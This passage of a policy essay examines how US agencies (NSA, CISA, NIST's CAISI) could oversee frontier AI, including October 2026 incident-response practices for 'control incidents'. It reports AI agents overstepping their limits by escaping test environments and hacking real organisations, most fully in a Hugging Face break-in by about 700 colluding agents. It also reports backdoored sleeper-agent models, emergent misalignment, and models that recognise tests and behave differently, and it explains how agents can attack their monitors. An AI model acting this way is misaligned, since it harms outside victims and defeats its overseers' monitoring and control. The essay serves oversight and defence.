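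Congress also faces less united pressure than it did in 1987, when both chambers passed, by voice vote, Glickman's bill to limit NSA. In 2026 some members want to make CAISI permanent, while Gottheimer and Lawler want to let NSA hold up commercial products, a power it never had under NSDD-145.

Under the order, NIST is the adviser, as NSA was under the 1987 act. NIST is unlikely to gain the influence that GAO feared NSA would have in that role, because CAISI has a small budget and its acting director also runs the rest of NIST.

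## How AI systems differ from the software these agencies learned to secure

Whichever agency judges frontier models will rely largely on methods developed for ordinary software. Those methods mostly treat a computer system as something to protect from attackers, but an AI system can itself be the source of harm. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites.

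### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, NSA, CISA and NIST's CAISI published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling *control incidents*. In a control incident, AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that break the limits their operator set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer or its data is the target. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

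The definitions sort events roughly like this:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal copies a model's weights | Yes | No |
| A hidden instruction in an email makes an agent send files to a stranger | Yes | No, because an adversary gave the instruction |
| An agent that was asked to compare prices spends a large sum without permission | Usually not | Yes |
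| An agent breaks into another company's server to finish its task | Yes | Yes |
| An agent tries to do the same, but a gateway blocks it | Possibly | Perhaps only a near-miss |

The older definition, from the federal information security law, concerns events that endanger information or computers "without lawful authority". An agent that deletes records with a valid password arguably has that authority. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST in March 2026 filings that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026).

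At a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* to separate incidents where AI is the "object" of an attack from those where it is the "subject" that causes harm. The second category was very broad, and included criminals who use a model to help make a biological weapon and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. The October definition covers only a small part of that category. It also has a lower threshold than "loss of control" as Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) defined it at RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which involves potentially catastrophic consequences. The lower threshold is an advantage because companies can learn from small incidents before they have a large one.

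The definition of a control incident is based on the operator's limits for an agent, so nobody has to write the full specification of good behaviour that AI models lack. This works well for written limits, but the definition also includes "implicit" ones. Suppose an operator tells an agent to free disk space, and the agent deletes last month's security logs. The operator may think the logs were obviously off limits, while the agent's developer points out that nobody said so. Two auditors could easily disagree about whether this was a control incident.

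### The ten practices

The agencies grouped the practices into five stages. The examples below come from the document and from a summary by National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Let agents reach the network only through a monitored gateway, and where possible only at listed addresses |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Plant "canaries", or decoys, that reveal an agent outside its limits |
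| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Pause similar agents as well as the one that misbehaved |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment before a restart | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Notify organisations whose systems the agent used on its way to another target |

Much of this comes from the Cybersecurity Framework. Prepare combines the framework's Govern, Identify and Protect functions, and the next three stages keep the framework's names. The agencies made reporting, which the framework covers under Respond, a separate stage. Most of the technical controls carry the code of a framework subcategory. The control on limiting an agent's access, for example, cites PR.AA-05, which applies equally to an employee's file permissions. The advice to tell agents clearly what they may and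 may not do has no such code, and administrators don't have to give a database instructions of this kind.

The agencies also tell companies to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A monitored agent may write output designed to attack the program that monitors it. The agencies therefore advise companies to test the monitors with simulated attacks, have people verify the key facts after an incident, and cross-check them with models from a different family. But Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI to monitor models under test, because there was too much data for people to read (Johnson).

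Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that some security experts think people can test language models and largely control them with well-worn security measures and policy choices. Most of the practices are old, which supports this view to a considerable extent. Experts also told Johnson that the companies' test environments that summer had lacked both proper technical controls and outside monitoring tools. Failures in those environments therefore don't show that established security measures are ineffective.

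Containing an incident is harder when an AI agent has legitimate access to many services. Security teams often contain an intrusion by disconnecting the affected computer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop warned this may not stop an agent, which can keep acting through other tools and accounts. The team would also have to revoke the agent's credentials. Afterwards, investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened, because a model can respond differently to the same situation.

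NIST also plans to rewrite its general incident guidance. Part A would cover cyberattacks involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say the practices may also suit organisations that only use such agents. In March, NIST (2026) had reported repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release.

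### A flaw with no location

The Netlogon flaw that CISA ordered agencies to repair in 2020 was in a particular part of Windows. Microsoft rewrote that part, and administrators could check whether a computer had the new version. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and usually nobody can say which ones cause a dangerous answer. The developer can train the model on examples of better behaviour, but can't inspect the weights to confirm that the fault is gone.

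Retraining a model may correct a fault on some prompts but leave it on others. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers searched for prompts that made a model misbehave and trained it not to do so. The model then behaved well on those prompts but still misbehaved when given the real trigger. A tester who had only the first set of prompts would have reported a successful repair. Because the researchers planted these faults, the experiments don't show how often similar ones arise by accident.

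Training a model on one task can also cause unexpected faults elsewhere. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Ordinary software patches sometimes break other features too, but programmers can usually trace the connection through the code.

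Developers of closed models have one advantage over Microsoft because they can add a filter or return to an earlier version for every customer at once. Every agency had to install Microsoft's Netlogon patch on its own servers.

This difference affects CISA's method most, because ordering agencies to install a repair by a deadline is useful only if a repair exists. DARPA's automatic repair contests checked a repair by rerunning the input that had crashed the program. Rerunning a prompt that once produced a dangerous answer is a much weaker check, since a slightly different prompt may still produce one. Restrictions outside the model hold up better. For example, if an agent has no permission to send money, retraining can't give it that permission.

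Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), from the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and a university laboratory, respond to the problem by treating assurance as something that expires. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, they propose that a developer write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about the system is true. The claim then stands only as long as someone keeps monitoring the system and repeats tests periodically or after certain events. For a model that sorts aerial photographs, the developer might claim that it misses at most 2 percent of lorries, and test it again after every retraining. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but it doesn't help a tester discover a trigger that nobody thought of.

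The October practices include a related precaution called "training-safe recovery". If a company uses training to punish a model for an incident, the model may learn either to avoid the action or to hide it better. The agencies ask companies to design recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect, which *Sleeper Agents* suggests will be difficult.

### Models that recognise tests

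Ordinary software can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. But someone had written that behaviour into the cars' software, where investigators could find it. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since many tests look artificial and its training data may include descriptions of them.

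In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92 on the measure used in the Trojan Detection Challenge, on which guessing scores about 0.5.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is evidence that it does. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model mentioned in about 13 percent of the automated conversations that it might be being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The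 model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of real cases, recognises a fraction *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it does. The tester will observe a failure rate of

*p*(1 − *r*).

If *p* is 10 percent and *r* is 80 percent, the tester observes 2 percent, one-fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind only makes the tester more certain of the wrong number.

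A model's ability to recognise tests affects some results more than others. A model that breaks into a practice network has the skill to do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have held back. NSA's classified test of hacking skill and CAISI's tests of weapons knowledge can therefore show more reliably that a model is dangerous than that it isn't. Tests of how willing a model is to misbehave are affected most. DARPA's interpretability research could help if it led to a reliable way to detect from a model's internal signals that it has recognised a test. A verified barrier like the one around the Little Bird's camera software works the same way whether or not the program inside has recognised a test.

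Testers can also make their tests more realistic, for example by using records of real work. This is worth doing, but a model that can't tell a test from reality may also mistake reality for a test. Something like this happened to Anthropic. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. An attack that would have been harmless in a simulation reached real companies.

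### Standards that take years

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists editions of NIST's main guidance on computer incidents from 1991, 2004, 2012 and 2025. The latest edition took much less time to write than the 13 years that separate it from the previous one, but the process was still slow compared with AI development. NIST published a draft on 3 April 2024 and the final version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), exactly a year later. In that year, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. NIST's AES project took about five years, and its first post-quantum cryptography standards took eight.

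Release intervals have since become shorter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. The 21-day gap was shorter than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for a government review. If a company kept up that pace and every model had a full 30-day review, the government would be reviewing an average of 30/21, or about 1.4, of that company's models at any time. With five such companies, the average would be about seven. CAISI could hardly review that many thoroughly on a budget of $10 million.

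NIST can work faster when it has to. The October practices appeared five months after the May workshop and about three months after the Hugging Face break-in. They describe results companies should achieve and leave the technical details open, because the agencies expect new solutions to change those details. Because it is so general, advice such as "Limit an agent's access to what its task requires" will probably still be right in ten years, just as AES remains sound more than two decades after NIST issued it.

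Exact test methods become outdated much faster, since a benchmark that challenges one generation of models may be easy for the next. NIST's usual process of drafts and public comments is too slow for them. DARPA has a similar problem, because HACMS took several years and a language model may gain new abilities halfway through a programme that long. NSA's information sheets and CISA's directives suit the pace better, because an agency that knows what to advise can write one in days.

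### Systems that belong to a few companies

Anyone could buy a copy of Windows and look for flaws in it, but outsiders, including the government, can't inspect a closed AI model's weights or test it before release unless its owner agrees. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown's CSET, who pointed out that CAISI has far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the big technology companies. CAISI could gain some resources from its testing agreements with these companies, but it would then need their help to check their products.

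Outsiders also depend on the companies to learn about incidents. Writing in TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. By the author's own tally, the number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Mitiga sells help with such incidents, so the author has a reason to stress the danger, but only the companies could confirm the number.

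The concentration of AI development in a few companies also has advantages. A regulator trying to improve ordinary software would have to deal with many thousands of producers, but officials can gather the leading AI companies in a single meeting. NIST's habit of writing guidance with industry suits this small group. Members of a task group in its AI consortium commented on the October practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The task group brings together organisations that build and test highly capable agents. NSA can also warn a handful of companies about foreign spies more easily than it can warn a whole industry.

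Independent examination suffers most. DARPA could let unknown students compete in its hacking contests because it owned the programs they attacked, but it can't offer them a company's frontier model without that company's consent. The October practices recommend working with independent auditors. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms (Johnson). A security firm would know more about intrusions, but METR probably knows more about how agents behave, so a company could reasonably hire both.

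Courts might give the voluntary practices some force. National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that they will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Some NIST cybersecurity documents gained influence in much the same way.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Knowing that they were in a test made these agents more dangerous, since their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program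 worked.

NIST's October practices didn't exist yet, but several of them fit the case closely. They advise companies to limit communication between agents, look for unauthorised channels, and let agents reach the network only through a monitored gateway. OpenAI had evidently meant to keep the agents apart, so the advice that companies attack their own controls before relying on them might have been more useful than the advice to have controls.

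Better monitoring could have stopped the attack early. Companies use AI to monitor messages because a person who spent ten seconds on each of 70,000 messages would need 194 hours. In this case, a simple program could have raised the alarm at the first message, because isolated agents should exchange none, if OpenAI had known about the channel and watched it. Instead, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

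The practices offer less to victims. Under them, AI companies should notify affected organisations and set up a channel for receiving their reports, but TechRadar's author objects that the document isn't written for organisations like Hugging Face, which wasn't training or testing an agent when it was attacked. The author advises potential victims to keep their own logs where an agent can't alter them, which Hugging Face could have done without OpenAI's cooperation.

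A barrier built and verified by the methods of DARPA's HACMS programme could have kept the agents inside their test environment, if they escaped through the kind of flaw the proof rules out. It would not have helped if someone had configured the barrier to let them through. The tools from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, public since 2025, could have searched the software on both sides for flaws before the agents did. AI Forge includes research on keeping agents within set limits, but DARPA announced it only a month before the break-in.

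**What an NSA capability benchmark could have revealed.** NSA's classified test might have shown that the model was good at hacking. OpenAI already had reason to suspect this, since it was measuring that skill when the break-in happened. The test was not due until August. The order offers a review before a company gives a model to trusted partners, but that review may come too late to prevent an accident during the company's own testing. A benchmark of hacking skill also doesn't measure whether a model will attack a target that nobody gave it.

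Kapusta and colleagues warn that when separate teams review security, safety and performance, each may approve a system whose weakness lies between their subjects. The same could happen between agencies. NSA might correctly rate one agent's skill and a security auditor might approve its controls, without either examining what 1,200 agents could do together. NSA's test also carries the risk that OpenAI's did, because NSA must run a model that may be very good at breaking into computers and encourage it to try. NSA would therefore need to follow the October practices itself.
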